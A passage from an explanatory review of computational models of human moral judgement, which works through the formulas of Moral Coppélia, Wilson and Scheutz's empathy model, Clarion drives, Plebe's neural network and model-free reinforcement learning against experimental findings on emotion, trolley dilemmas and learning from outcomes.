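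To represent stable differences between people, the team also used HEXACO, a model of personality with six dimensions, and focused on honesty-humility. People who score high on this dimension are sincere, dislike fraud, don't take advantage of others and have little interest in wealth or status. Earlier research had linked the trait strongly to criminal choices.

The satisfaction formula used all three measures. A person's perceived risk represented the expected utility of the crime, and the negative feelings it aroused represented the expected emotional state. Honesty-humility set the weight of morality, and the rational and emotional parts shared the remaining weight.

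The 2014 paper prints the formula for that last step with a plus sign:

rational weight = (1 − moral weight) + rational share × tuned factor

and likewise for emotion. Suppose that an honest person's moral weight is 0.6, that the two shares are 0.5 each and that the tuned factors are 1. The rational and emotional weights would then be 0.9 each, and the three weights would add up to 2.4. Since the surrounding text speaks of distributing the remaining weight, Pontier and colleagues almost certainly meant to multiply. That gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for each, and a total of 1.

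With the corrected formula, personality can reverse a decision. Suppose a theft has a morality of −0.8, a utility of 0.5 and an expected emotional state of 0.6 (invented numbers again). For the honest person, satisfaction is −0.48 + 0.1 + 0.12 = −0.26. For someone with a moral weight of 0.1, it is −0.08 + 0.225 + 0.27, or about 0.42. If not stealing scores 0, only the second person steals, even though both agree on how wrong, how risky and how pleasant the theft would be.

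In the study, 153 participants read four scenarios and estimated how likely they were to make the criminal choice. They also rated the perceived risk and the negative feelings the situation gave them, and Pontier and colleagues measured their honesty-humility. The researchers paired each participant with a simulated agent. They tuned the model's parameters to the first half of the participants and used the same settings to predict the choices of the second half.

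The 2014 paper describes the prediction error in the second half as "relatively low" and reports that the full model predicted better than versions based on moral, rational or affective factors alone. It gives no figures for the fit or the error and refers to a 2013 conference paper on the study.

A low error is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most participants gave similar answers, a program that printed the same number for everyone would also have a low error. The comparison with the restricted versions is more useful. A model with more factors always has an advantage on the data used to tune it, but not necessarily on new people, so this prediction could have failed, unlike the trolley simulation. The full model's success suggests that the factors carry at least partly different information.

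However, the held-out participants answered questions about the same four crime scenarios as the participants used for tuning, so the study can't show how well the tuned model would predict answers about a fifth.

It also can't show that Moral Coppélia's structure was needed. If the crime has the same morality score M for everyone, and h is a person's moral weight, U the utility and E the emotional state, satisfaction with the corrected weights is

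hM + (1 − h)(rU + sE)

where r and s are the two shares multiplied by their tuned factors. Multiplied out, this becomes hM + rU + sE − rhU − shE. A statistician would recognise it as a regression on honesty, risk and feelings, with two extra terms in which honesty changes the effect of the other two. An ordinary regression with those terms could fit the first half at least as well, provided that satisfaction translates into the stated probability along a straight line. Whether it would also predict the second half as well is an empirical question. The comparisons in the 2014 paper are all with cut-down versions of the same model, so they don't answer it.

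Two members of the team, van Gelder and de Vries, took a conventional alternative approach in *Rational Misbehavior?*, which examined how self-control and morality relate to criminal choices through the hot and cool modes. They gave undergraduates scenarios about illegal downloading and insurance fraud, and used structural equation modelling, which estimates several regressions together.

That line of research also gives personality a different role. In *Understanding criminal decision-making*, a later test with three scenarios, people with more honesty-humility perceived more risk and felt worse about the crime, which partly explained their weaker intentions to offend. In Moral Coppélia, honesty instead increases the weight of morality, which leaves less weight for risk and feelings. If the model is right, a given increase in risk should deter honest people less than dishonest ones. The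 extra terms in the regression would test this directly, and the result would be more revealing than a low overall error.

All the variables in the study came from the same respondents, who rated the risk, their feelings and their own likely behaviour. Someone who has decided that he would cheat his insurer may then rate the risk as low to make his answers consistent, in which case his choice explains the rating, not the reverse. People who like to present themselves well may claim to be honest, worried and law-abiding. Both habits would make choices easier to predict, including in the second half of the sample, so holding out participants doesn't remove the problem. Experimenters could reduce it by varying the stated chance of being caught or by measuring fear without asking about it. They would still be studying intentions, and many people who imagine committing a crime would never do so.

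The emotion model also played little part, because the participants rated how the crime made them feel and the agent did not have to infer those feelings from the scenario. If an agent faced a new crime and had no human partner to question, a programmer would have to fill in its beliefs about excitement, fear and guilt, as in the trolley case.

The participants estimated what they would do, not whether it was right. A person can think insurance fraud is wrong and still put the chance that he would commit it at 40%. A program that predicts his behaviour well must therefore sometimes choose fraud, which makes it unsuitable as his adviser. Pontier and colleagues hoped one robot could do both jobs if its affective, personality and rational parts could be switched on or off. With the parts on, it could anticipate a potential offender's next action, and with the moral reasoner in charge, it could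 act as his "better half" and try to talk him out of it.

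## Empathy weights, motives and simulated brain circuits, 2014 to 2018

Moral Coppélia sums terms for emotion, morality and self-interest. Other researchers of the same period modelled emotion differently. Jason Wilson and Matthias Scheutz used empathy to scale the value of what happens to each person. Shane Bretz and Ron Sun replaced the conflict between emotion and reason with competing drives. Alessio Plebe simulated brain circuits for emotion that learned from an angry face. Meanwhile, psychologists were finding that people's feelings predict their moral judgements less well than the dual-process theory suggests.

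### Multiplying by empathy

Many people who would turn the trolley onto a stranger would not turn it onto their own child. The same number of people die in both cases, and in the same way, so a model needs some input about who the victim is. Wilson and Scheutz proposed empathy as this input in their 2015 paper, *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*.

Their model treats an action as a sequence of states. Each state is a list of facts, such as "the trolley is moving" or "one person is dead", and each fact has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The model adds up the utilities of all the facts in all the states, but first it multiplies the utility of any fact that is a means to the agent's goal by a number μ, which is greater than 1. Wilson and Scheutz call the total the moral expectation:

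Moral expectation = sum of (means multiplier × utility)

The multiplier is 1 for facts that are not means. The model calculates one total for acting and one for doing nothing, and treats the option with the higher total as more permissible.

The multiplier softens the principle of double effect by giving more weight to harm used as a means without forbidding it. It is therefore compatible with approval in the loop case, where most people approve even though the victim's body stops the trolley.

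The values in this example are invented, but they follow the order that Wilson and Scheutz used. Five living people are worth 2, one living person 1, pushing someone −1, the trolley hitting one person −1.5, one death −2 and five deaths −10. Each fact counts once, and μ is 4.

| Option | Calculation | Moral expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley (switch case) | −1.5 − 2 + 2 | −1.5 |
| Turn the trolley (loop case) | 4 × (−1.5) − 2 + 2 | −6 |
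| Do nothing | 1 − 10 | −9 |
| Push the man | 4 × (−1) + 4 × (−1.5) − 2 + 2 | −10 |

In the footbridge case, the push and the collision are both means of stopping the trolley, so both count four times. The death isn't a means, because the man's body would stop the trolley even if he survived. In the loop case, only the collision is a means. The agent therefore turns the trolley in both track cases, with a smaller margin in the loop, and refuses to push. Any μ between 3.6 and 6 gives these three verdicts.

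Wilson and Scheutz compared their scores with the permissibility ratings that John Mikhail published in 2007 for six versions of the trolley problem. The correlation was 0.949, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Actions that most people accepted scored higher than doing nothing, and those rated least permissible scored lower. In one scenario, 48% of people accepted the action, and its score was very close to that of doing nothing. The fit was worse when the researchers removed the multiplier or gave the facts equal utilities.

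This is a better result than matching two known verdicts, because the model also had to roughly match the degree of approval. But there were only six scenarios, and most of the model came from the researchers' intuition. They ranked fourteen facts by utility, from five people being alive to five people being dead, and required five deaths to count five times as much as one. They put throwing the switch above zero and pushing a person below it, so an objection to pushing was built into the model before the multiplier applied. They also wrote out the sequence of states for each scenario by hand and marked which facts were means. A simulation to do this automatically was still under development.

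They report that changing the order of the utilities could have a great effect, but that changing the values within that order had none. In the example above, however, changing the value of pushing from −1 to −0.5 preserves the order and raises the score for pushing to −8, which makes pushing permissible. They probably varied only the size of the steps between neighbouring facts. If every utility is a whole number of steps, changing the step size multiplies all the scores by the same amount and can't change a correlation. Equal steps also conflict with the rule about five deaths. Five deaths are only two places below one death in the ranking, so they could count five times as much as one death only if being hit by a trolley had a positive value.

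Empathy enters as a second multiplier:

Moral expectation = sum of (means multiplier × utility × empathy)

It applies to every fact about a person, including good ones, and is 1 for facts about things such as the trolley. It is itself a product:

Empathy = prosocial concern × cognitive empathy × emotional empathy

Cognitive empathy is the agent's estimate of what the other person feels. Everyone on the tracks is presumably afraid, so Wilson and Scheutz set this value to −1 throughout. Emotional empathy is the ability to share the feeling, which they assume grows with kinship. It equals 1 + c × genetic relatedness, where c is a constant and relatedness is 0 for a stranger and 0.5 for a son. Prosocial concern is the motivation to help. It equals ρ, a value greater than 1, if the person is two years old, and 1 otherwise.

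As printed, these formulas make the agent pleased when its relatives die. Cognitive empathy is negative and the other two factors are positive, so their product is negative, and multiplying it by the negative utility of a death gives a positive result. According to the text, prosocial concern should also be negative so that the two minus signs cancel, and the model makes sense only with that correction.

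With c at 4, an adult son has an empathy weight of 3 and a cousin 1.5. If the cousin is on the side track, turning the trolley scores −3.25 and doing nothing scores −8.5, so the agent turns it. If the son is there instead, turning the trolley scores −8.5 and doing nothing scores −7, so the agent lets the five die.

Wilson and Scheutz tested this version on data from *Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which asked people whether they would flip the switch. The study varied the lone person's age (2, 20, 45 or 70) and the family relationship. The model's scores correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who flipped the switch. Wherever doing nothing scored higher, fewer than half of the participants flipped it. The model gives the same weight to a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, and its designers say more levels of concern would have improved the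 fit.

These data support the idea that kinship and youth matter, but they don't show that empathy acts as a multiplier. A model that subtracted points for killing a relative or a toddler would also produce lower scores where fewer people flip the switch. Distinguishing the two models requires a case in which the people saved are also relatives. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) cite a study by Kurzban and colleagues in which people were more willing to sacrifice one brother for five brothers than one stranger for five strangers. A penalty for killing a brother predicts the reverse, unless the model also gives credit for saving brothers.

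The multiplier predicts this result in a switch case because it triples the value of the five lives as well as the one. In the example, the advantage of turning the trolley grows from 7.5 to 22.5. But in the footbridge case it triples a disadvantage, from 1 to 3, so the formula predicts that people will be less willing to push a brother to save five brothers than to push a stranger to save five strangers. An experiment with both dilemmas would be a much stricter test of the formula than the correlation of 0.85.

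Wilson and Scheutz also applied the model to a study in which the lone person belonged to the participant's own group and the other five belonged to a wider group. Participants could turn the trolley, let the five die or sacrifice themselves. They were least likely to turn the trolley and kill the member of their own group, and the model ranked the three options in the same order. This is weak evidence because there were only three options to rank, and the researchers had never tested how the model handles self-sacrifice on its own.

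### Competing drives

In the dual-process theory, emotion opposes sacrificing one person to save five, and calculation supports it. Bretz and Sun (2018), in *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, started from motives, because calculation alone would not make someone pull the switch. She would also have to want to save the five.

They used Clarion, a model from Sun's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Like LIDA, it is meant to model the mind in general, not just morality. Clarion pairs explicit rules with neural networks. The rules can guide the networks, and skills the networks acquire by practice can later become rules.

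A Clarion tutorial by Wilson, Helie and Sun, *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* (this is Nicholas Wilson, not Jason), divides the basic motives into low-level and high-level drives. Hunger is a low-level drive. High-level drives include caring for people in need, which Clarion calls nurturance, and honour, which means following codes of behaviour and avoiding blame. In the usual version of Clarion, the strength of a drive is

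Drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus is how strongly the situation appeals to the drive, and the deficit is how much the agent currently needs to satisfy it. Food has little effect on someone who has just eaten. The gain and the baseline are adjustable constants. A metacognitive module, which monitors and directs the rest of the system, then sets the goal that the active drives support most.

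An invented example shows how this could produce the trolley verdicts. The gain is 1 and the baseline is 0. The five people on the track provide a stimulus of 0.7 for nurturance. Killing someone provides a stimulus for honour of 0.3 if the agent turns a trolley and 0.9 if she pushes a man. If the deficit is 0.8 for both drives, nurturance has a strength of 0.56 in both cases, while honour has a strength of 0.24 in the switch case and 0.72 in the footbridge case, so the agent turns the trolley but doesn't push. For an agent who cares less about blame, with a deficit of 0.5 for honour, the strength of honour in the footbridge case falls to 0.45, and she pushes.

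Bretz and Sun built on earlier work by Sun that put human motivation at the centre of moral judgement. They compared their model with one based on conflict between emotion and reason, the kind of theory that *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* had supported with brain scans. They report that their model accounts for human moral judgement more accurately. Their simulations reproduced the data that had originally supported the conflict theory, as well as a wider range of data.

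If both models can produce the original data, those data no longer favour the conflict theory, but they don't favour Bretz and Sun's model either, so Bretz and Sun's case rests on the additional data. A model with many drives should be able to account for more findings than a model with two forces, because it has more quantities to adjust. In the invented example, one stimulus value for pushing determines the verdict, as one distress value did in Moral Coppélia. Drives have the advantage that researchers can measure them outside the dilemma. They could ask people how much they care about blame, set the deficits accordingly and predict who will push.

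### An apple, a plus sign and an angry face

None of these models has to learn that an action upsets someone. Plebe, of the University of Messina, wanted a network that could. *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (2014) describes simulated brain areas joined in two circuits. In the first, the orbitofrontal cortex combines vision and taste to learn what is rewarding, with help from the ventral striatum. In the second, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs that reward against negative emotion from the amygdala. The simulated areas are tiny, with only 144 units in the ventromedial area, from which Plebe reads the decision.

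The connections follow a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. A correction keeps the total strength of the connections from growing without limit.

The network receives an image of a square scene with either an apple or a plus sign somewhere in it, and a grid of four numbers representing how the object tastes. In the first stage of training, it learned that apples taste good. After 5,000 rounds it took the apple about 60% of the time, and by the end of this stage about 90%, while it took the plus sign less than 5% of the time.

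In the second stage, apples in the bottom right quarter of the scene belonged to somebody else. When an apple appeared there, a drawing of a sad and angry face followed. The amygdala, inactive until then, learned to connect those apples with the face. By the end, the network took forbidden apples less than 1% of the time and free ones more than 90% of the time. Plebe concluded that the network had learned a moral rule.

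The network did not learn the whole rule, because Plebe supplied part of it himself. He read decisions from the 144 units by first identifying which of them responded most distinctively to free apples, forbidden apples and plus signs. A fixed table then converted the category into an action: take free apples, ignore the rest. The network learned to tell the three situations apart, but the instruction to leave forbidden apples alone was in the table. If Plebe had written "take" beside "forbidden apple", the same trained network would have taken the forbidden apples nearly every time.

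It is also hard to tell how much the emotion contributed. The forbidden apples always appeared in the same quarter, so the network might have learned to distinguish them by position alone. Plebe does not report a run without the face for comparison. The face followed every apple that appeared in the forbidden area, whether or not the network took it, so the network could not learn that its own action had upset the owner.

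Still, this is the only one of the models in which the negative value of a situation comes from another person's reaction. Wilson and Scheutz, for example, entered the badness of pushing by hand. Plebe expected his model's contribution to moral science to be modest, and a follow-up, Plebe (2015), *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour*, still covered only the theft of food. Neither version adds up benefits for everyone affected, so if the owner had plenty of apples and the thief was starving, the network could not take that into account.

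### Whether feelings cause verdicts

All these designs assume that something like emotion helps produce a verdict. Brain scans alone can't establish this. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, point out that a brain area linked with emotion may be active because a feeling leads to the verdict, because the verdict leads to a feeling, or because the situation causes both separately. A model with an emotion term could fit the data in all three cases, but it would describe how people judge only if the feeling leads to the verdict.

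In *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* (2016), Horne and Powell measured participants' emotions directly. Participants rated their emotions, searched for Waldo in a few pictures to take their minds off the ratings, read one dilemma and rated their emotions again. Then they judged the action in the dilemma on a scale from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate).

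When 261 participants considered the dilemmas that Greene and colleagues had used in the scanner, they reported strong emotional reactions, especially to the personal dilemmas. But these feelings predicted their verdicts poorly. Hostility, which includes anger and disgust, was the best predictor, yet its correlation with approval was only −0.18, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in verdicts. Guilt and general negative feeling had no reliable correlation with the verdicts.

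The old dilemmas were also flawed because all the personal ones seemed to involve physical harm, compared with about half of the impersonal ones. A separate group of participants rated the personal ones as more harmful and more graphic. Horne and Powell therefore adapted eight pairs of dilemmas in which the two versions were as similar as possible. In one pair, someone must seal off a module to save a space station from a fire. In the personal version, the agent must push an astronaut back into the module. In the impersonal version, the agent must press a switch that closes the door before he gets out.

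With these pairs, 616 participants had almost equally strong feelings about the personal and impersonal versions. Their average approval still differed as much as before, at 2.98 for the personal versions and 3.75 for the impersonal ones. By Horne and Powell's figures, anger and disgust accounted for only about 4% of that difference.

This result counts against the simplest dual-process program, which attributes the entire difference between the switch and the footbridge to the strength of the alarm. If the alarm is a feeling that people can report, it is far too similar in the two versions to explain that difference. The result is easier to reconcile with Wilson and Scheutz's model without empathy, which attributes the difference to the structure of the action and a fixed dislike of pushing.

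The experiment is less relevant to Moral Coppélia, which uses anticipated emotions. Horne and Powell explicitly asked participants how they felt at that moment, not how they would feel in the situation, and they suggest that anticipated emotions may have a stronger influence. Their method would also miss unconscious feelings, and asking people about their emotions may lead them to discount those emotions when they judge.

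### Disgust in the laboratory

Correlations don't establish causation, so other researchers tried to change people's feelings and see whether their verdicts changed. Most induced disgust, for example with a messy desk or a foul smell, because it is easier and more ethical to produce than anger. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01. Many of the experiments also had flaws that could have inflated the result, so Landy and Goodwin regard their estimate as an upper limit.

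Later experiments haven't shown that disgust makes moral judgements harsher. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two large studies, with 1,412 participants in total, that found no direct effect on severity. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand into imitation vomit, ice water or lukewarm water while they judged offences. The ice water produced the harshest verdicts, which suggests that discomfort in general may matter more than disgust.

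People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and moral condemnation, based on 72,443 people. But this correlation reflects differences between people, which could have many causes, such as upbringing.

A model's verdicts should therefore not change much with a passing mood. Moral Coppélia meets this condition because the current mood usually cancels out of its formula, though this is probably accidental.

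### The case for an emotional contribution

May and Kumar accept that a bad smell has little effect on moral judgement. They think there is better evidence that emotions about the act itself, which they call integral emotions, influence it. For example, people report disgust at cheating and exploitation, although nothing about these acts is physically disgusting. This could be because disgust contributes to the verdict, or because people feel disgust once they have judged the act to be wrong.

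Moral verdicts can certainly change feelings. People who give up meat for moral reasons come to find it disgusting, even if they were not especially prone to disgust beforehand. To represent this change, a model would need a link from verdicts back to feelings. LIDA's design has something like this link, because conclusions the agent reached by deliberation can later become quick emotional reactions.

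Brain damage provides stronger evidence of a cause than observation alone, because damage removes a function. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (Christensen and Gomila, 2026) describes a 2007 study of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to process emotion. These patients mostly gave utilitarian answers and judged personal and impersonal dilemmas the same way.

Any model with an emotion term can be tested against this finding by switching the term off. In the trolley example for Moral Coppélia, an agent with no weight on emotion pushes the man, as many of the patients would. In Wilson and Scheutz's model, setting the empathy weight to 1 for everyone doesn't change the answer in the footbridge case, because the refusal comes from the means multiplier and the negative value of pushing. The model could reproduce the patients' answers only if the damage weakened one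 of those two quantities, which would mean that emotion was already part of it.

Psychopathy, which involves reduced sympathy and guilt from childhood, allows the same comparison. In some studies, psychopaths could not reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. People whose ventromedial cortex is damaged in adulthood do not show the same apparent deficits in moral judgement, though they often behave badly. May and Kumar conclude that emotion may be needed to develop moral judgement, even if it matters less for using that judgement later.

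### Criticism of the two-system picture

Christensen and Gomila reject the division into an emotional system and a reasoning one. They and their colleagues had produced a new set of dilemmas that varied four factors independently: whether the harm is personal, whether it is avoidable, whether it is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. Participants rated what they would do from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it").

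People gave clear answers in either direction quickly and ratings near the middle of the scale slowly, whether or not the harm was personal. Christensen and Gomila interpret slow answers as a sign of conflict between two options, not of reasoning about consequences. People found personal and impersonal dilemmas equally emotionally arousing, but across all the dilemmas, the more arousing ones received more deontological verdicts.

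The reaction times are a problem for the view that utilitarian answers are always slow, but less of a problem for a program that compares the number of lives saved with the strength of an alarm. If nearly everyone approves of the sacrifice in a dilemma, the alarm is presumably weak, and the program's designer should expect a fast utilitarian answer. Greene and colleagues had found slow approval in dilemmas where people had an aversion to overcome. A model that produces graded scores, like Wilson and Scheutz's, could make the more precise prediction that answers get slower as the scores for acting and doing nothing get closer.

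Christensen and Gomila make a stronger argument from a 2012 experiment by Ugazio and colleagues, in which disgust made people more deontological and anger made them more utilitarian. Disgust motivates people to withdraw, whereas anger motivates them to approach and act. If this is right, a single number for the strength of emotion can't work, because equally strong feelings can favour either option. Drives can represent this more naturally, since each one favours a particular goal.

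The laboratory evidence on specific emotions is inconsistent, though. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, subliminal disgust made people slightly more willing to accept harm, the opposite of what the researchers had expected and of what Ugazio and colleagues found. The direction of the effect depended on how sensitive each participant was to disgust. Disgust also had little effect in the larger analyses, so results like these are a poor basis for designing a separate rule for each emotion.

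Pontier and colleagues' suggestion that people refuse to push the man because he is close by has some support. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone who felt physically closer. Like Silicon Coppélia, the empathy model has no input for physical distance, but Wilson and Scheutz could add one to emotional empathy, which already measures how connected the agent is to the victim.

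Emotion could play a large role in moral judgment over a lifetime even though its effects in the laboratory are small. *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?*, a set of lecture notes, compares feelings to watching objects move. Briefly changing what someone sees may not change her beliefs about physics, but those beliefs came from years of watching things fall. Similarly, years of feeling bad about hurting people could shape a person's moral views, even though a bad smell today doesn't change them.

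On this account, emotion belongs in the procedure for learning values, and the final calculation may not need a separate term for it. Plebe's network is a crude example. Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) developed a related idea, that aversion to an act such as pushing is a value learned from past experience.

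## Learning from outcomes when to follow rules, 2013 to 2026

Cushman proposed a new distinction between the two sides of a moral conflict, separating the value of an act, such as pushing someone, from the value of an outcome, such as five people staying alive. In the dual-process theory, the two sides are emotion and reason, but Cushman thought each side needs both. Calculation needs a motive, as Bretz and Sun also argued, and people have to recognise a push as a push before they can recoil from it.

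These two kinds of value match two methods in reinforcement learning, a field of computer science about programs that learn from reward and punishment. A model-based program builds a model of how the world works and chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. A model-free program keeps one number for each action in each kind of situation, which reflects how well the action has turned out in the past but not why.

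Rats seem to use both methods. In a standard experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because the lever has kept the value it gained in training. Cushman thinks pushing someone works the same way, except that its value is negative. Most of the pushes that people have given or seen since childhood led to tears or a scolding, whereas flipping a switch rarely hurts anyone.

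### Three punished pushes

After each experience, a model-free learner updates the value of the act:

New value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing, each punishment counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first punishment lowers the value to −0.5. The second is less surprising, so it lowers the value by only 0.25, to −0.75. The third lowers it to −0.875.

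Years later, she stands on the footbridge. Her model-based system predicts that pushing the man would save a net four lives, and it assigns pushing a value of 0.8, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If she gives both systems equal weight, her overall value for pushing is the average of the values the two systems assign to it.

| Punished pushes in childhood | Learned value of pushing | Average with 0.8 |
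|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 3 | −0.875 | −0.0375 |

After three punishments, she refuses to push, although she still believes that pushing would do more good. In the switch case, the act has a learned value of 0 and the average is 0.4, so she turns the trolley.

These numbers are invented, like the distress values in Moral Coppélia, and they produce the two verdicts just as easily. But a learned value has a source outside the dilemma, where researchers can look for it. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend harmful acts, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar harmless movement. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so an aversion to the expected outcome can't explain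 the reaction. In later studies, people who disliked the idea of stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were also more likely to reject utilitarian sacrifices, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. How much they disliked seeing someone get hurt predicted their verdicts weakly or not at all.

Most of these people had never shot anyone, and hardly anybody has pushed a man off a bridge, so few could have learned the value of these acts by doing them. Cushman answers that people also learn it from films, from watching others and from what they are told. This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it from brain imaging, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure everything a person has seen or been told. He also predicts a difference that physical force alone would not explain. A typical way of harming someone, such as pushing with the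 hands, should seem worse than an unusual one, such as pushing with the buttocks, even if the force is the same.

The theory also covers the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Model-free learning can attach a value to a step in a plan as well as to a movement, and plans that contain the step "harm a person" have usually ended badly. The footbridge and loop plans contain this step, but the switch plan does not. If the step carries a modest penalty and pushing adds another, approval should be highest for the switch, lower for the loop and lowest for the footbridge. Both large samples in the first section show this order.

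Model-free learning also offers an explanation for omission bias, which the designers of MoralDM wrote in as a rule. The brain circuits for this kind of learning encode the value of available actions much more than the value of doing nothing. Killing someone can therefore trigger a learned aversion, whereas people have to think about the outcome to condemn letting him die, which is slower.

### Shocks for a stranger

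If Cushman is right, people should rely heavily on model-free learning when they find out which of their actions hurt others. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested this with electric shocks. The analysis covers 36 of the 41 participants, who made 272 choices each. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others for a stranger. At the end, each received a tenth of the moderately painful shocks accumulated for them.

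In each trial, the participant first chose between two images. Each image led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other image's zone the rest of the time. In the zone, she chose between two pictures, after which a shock might follow. The chance of a shock drifted over the session, so she had to keep learning.

The unusual transitions show whether a person's learning is model-free or model-based. Suppose she picks image A but by chance lands in B's zone and causes a shock. A model-free learner associates the shock with A and switches to B, while a model-based learner stays with A because she reasons that the danger is in B's zone and that B is the image most likely to lead there.

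Participants showed both model-free and model-based patterns. The model-free pattern, switching after a shock regardless of how they had reached it, was stronger when the shocks were for the stranger. The model-based pattern was about equally strong for both recipients. Inattention alone evidently doesn't explain the difference, because it would have made participants respond less to the stranger's shocks.

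Lockwood and colleagues compared several models of the choices. The best one had five parameters: learning rates for shocks and for escapes, the randomness of choices, the tendency to repeat the last choice, and the weight given to model-based versus model-free learning. In a second comparison, the best version let only that weight depend on the recipient. It was 0.55 when participants protected themselves and 0.45 when they protected the stranger.

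This supports Cushman's account only modestly. A weight of 0.45 is close to an even split between model-free and model-based learning. A single weight can also raise one only by lowering the other, so it can't represent the simpler analysis's finding of more model-free learning with no loss of model-based learning. The larger problem is that choosing between two images is very different from facing a moral dilemma. The participants already wanted to spare the stranger and only had to learn how, so the experiment doesn't show where an aversion to pushing comes from.

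### Learning which strategy to trust

Someone whose white lie goes wrong may conclude that lying is a bad idea or, more generally, that she shouldn't try to outsmart moral rules. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, looked for the more general kind of lesson, which they call metacognitive because it is about how to decide. They ran four experiments with 2,328 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom.

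Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, most based on real events, and saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma. One is set on a sinking ferry in 1987. A man frozen by fear or cold is blocking a rope ladder, and the people below him will probably drown unless someone pushes him off. Cost-benefit reasoning, which compares the expected good and bad outcomes, favours pushing him, but the rule against killing forbids it.

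For half of the participants, cost-benefit reasoning always led to the better outcome. If they pushed the man, he died and everyone else climbed to safety. If they didn't, everyone drowned. For the other half, following the rule always led to the better outcome. If they left the man alone, he soon fell off by himself and the rest escaped. If they pushed him, his foot caught the ladder and brought it down, and nobody got out.

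In eight of the dilemmas, including the ferry, cost-benefit reasoning favoured acting and the rule favoured doing nothing. In the other five, the reverse was true. For example, a vet who develops vaccines through animal experiments could follow a rule against killing animals by quitting her job, although the research might save many more animals than it harms.

Participants shifted towards whichever strategy worked. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when that strategy succeeded, and fell from 56% to 44% when following rules succeeded. Nearly a third of the group for whom cost-benefit reasoning succeeded still followed the rule in the last dilemma, even though every earlier rule-based choice had turned out badly.

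### The learning model

Maier and colleagues' model first chooses between two strategies, following a rule or using cost-benefit reasoning, and the strategy then determines the option. The model learns how much to rely on each strategy. Moral Coppélia instead scores the options directly.

They wrote a model-free and a model-based version. The model-free version updates the value of a strategy in the same way that the example of the punished pushes updated the value of an act. The outcome is the participant's rating of how good or bad the consequences were, from −100 to 100, divided by 100. Suppose both strategies start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. A participant pushes the man off the ladder and rates the result at 60, so the value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.3. In the next dilemma she follows the rule and rates the result at −80, so the value of following rules falls to −0.4.

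A standard formula turns these values into a probability:

P(cost-benefit) = e^(τC) / (e^(τC) + e^(τR))

C is the value of cost-benefit reasoning, R is the value of following rules, and τ sets how consistently the person picks the strategy with the higher value. If τ is 2, she has about an 80% chance of using cost-benefit reasoning in the third dilemma.

The model-based version estimates how often each strategy leads to a good outcome. It starts with a few imaginary outcomes for each strategy, say two good and two bad, and adds each real outcome to the count. After the same two dilemmas, cost-benefit reasoning has three good outcomes out of five and rules have two out of five. Using 0.6 and 0.4 in the formula instead of C and R gives a probability of about 60%. This version ignores how good or bad an outcome was.

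Neither version of the model can judge a dilemma without labels from the researchers, who marked one option in each as the cost-benefit choice and the other as the rule choice. The model predicts which of the two a person will pick. It has no separate term for emotion, but feelings can affect its predictions through the ratings. In the fourth experiment, participants who reacted emotionally to the outcomes showed more evidence of metacognitive learning.

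### Strategies or acts

Participants might have learned something simpler, such as "acting turns out well" or "it's better to stay out of it", which could look a lot like learning about strategies. When rules succeed, doing nothing is the right choice in eight of the 13 dilemmas, so someone who learns only to always do nothing will follow the rule 62% of the time without having learned anything about rules. The actual rate of rule-following at the end of the first experiment was 56%.

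Maier and colleagues therefore fitted rival models that apply the same formulas to acting and not acting, along with models that don't learn. They estimated the share of participants whose choices each kind of model explained best. The table also gives the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations, on the part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale about harming some people for the greater good.

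| Experiment | Participants | Learned about strategies when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded | Learned about strategies when rules succeeded | Difference on the utilitarianism scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | not modelled | not modelled | 0.56 |
| 2 | 380 | 89% | 28% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 834 | 93% | 36% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 727 | 86% | 42% | tested only with strategy learning taken into account |

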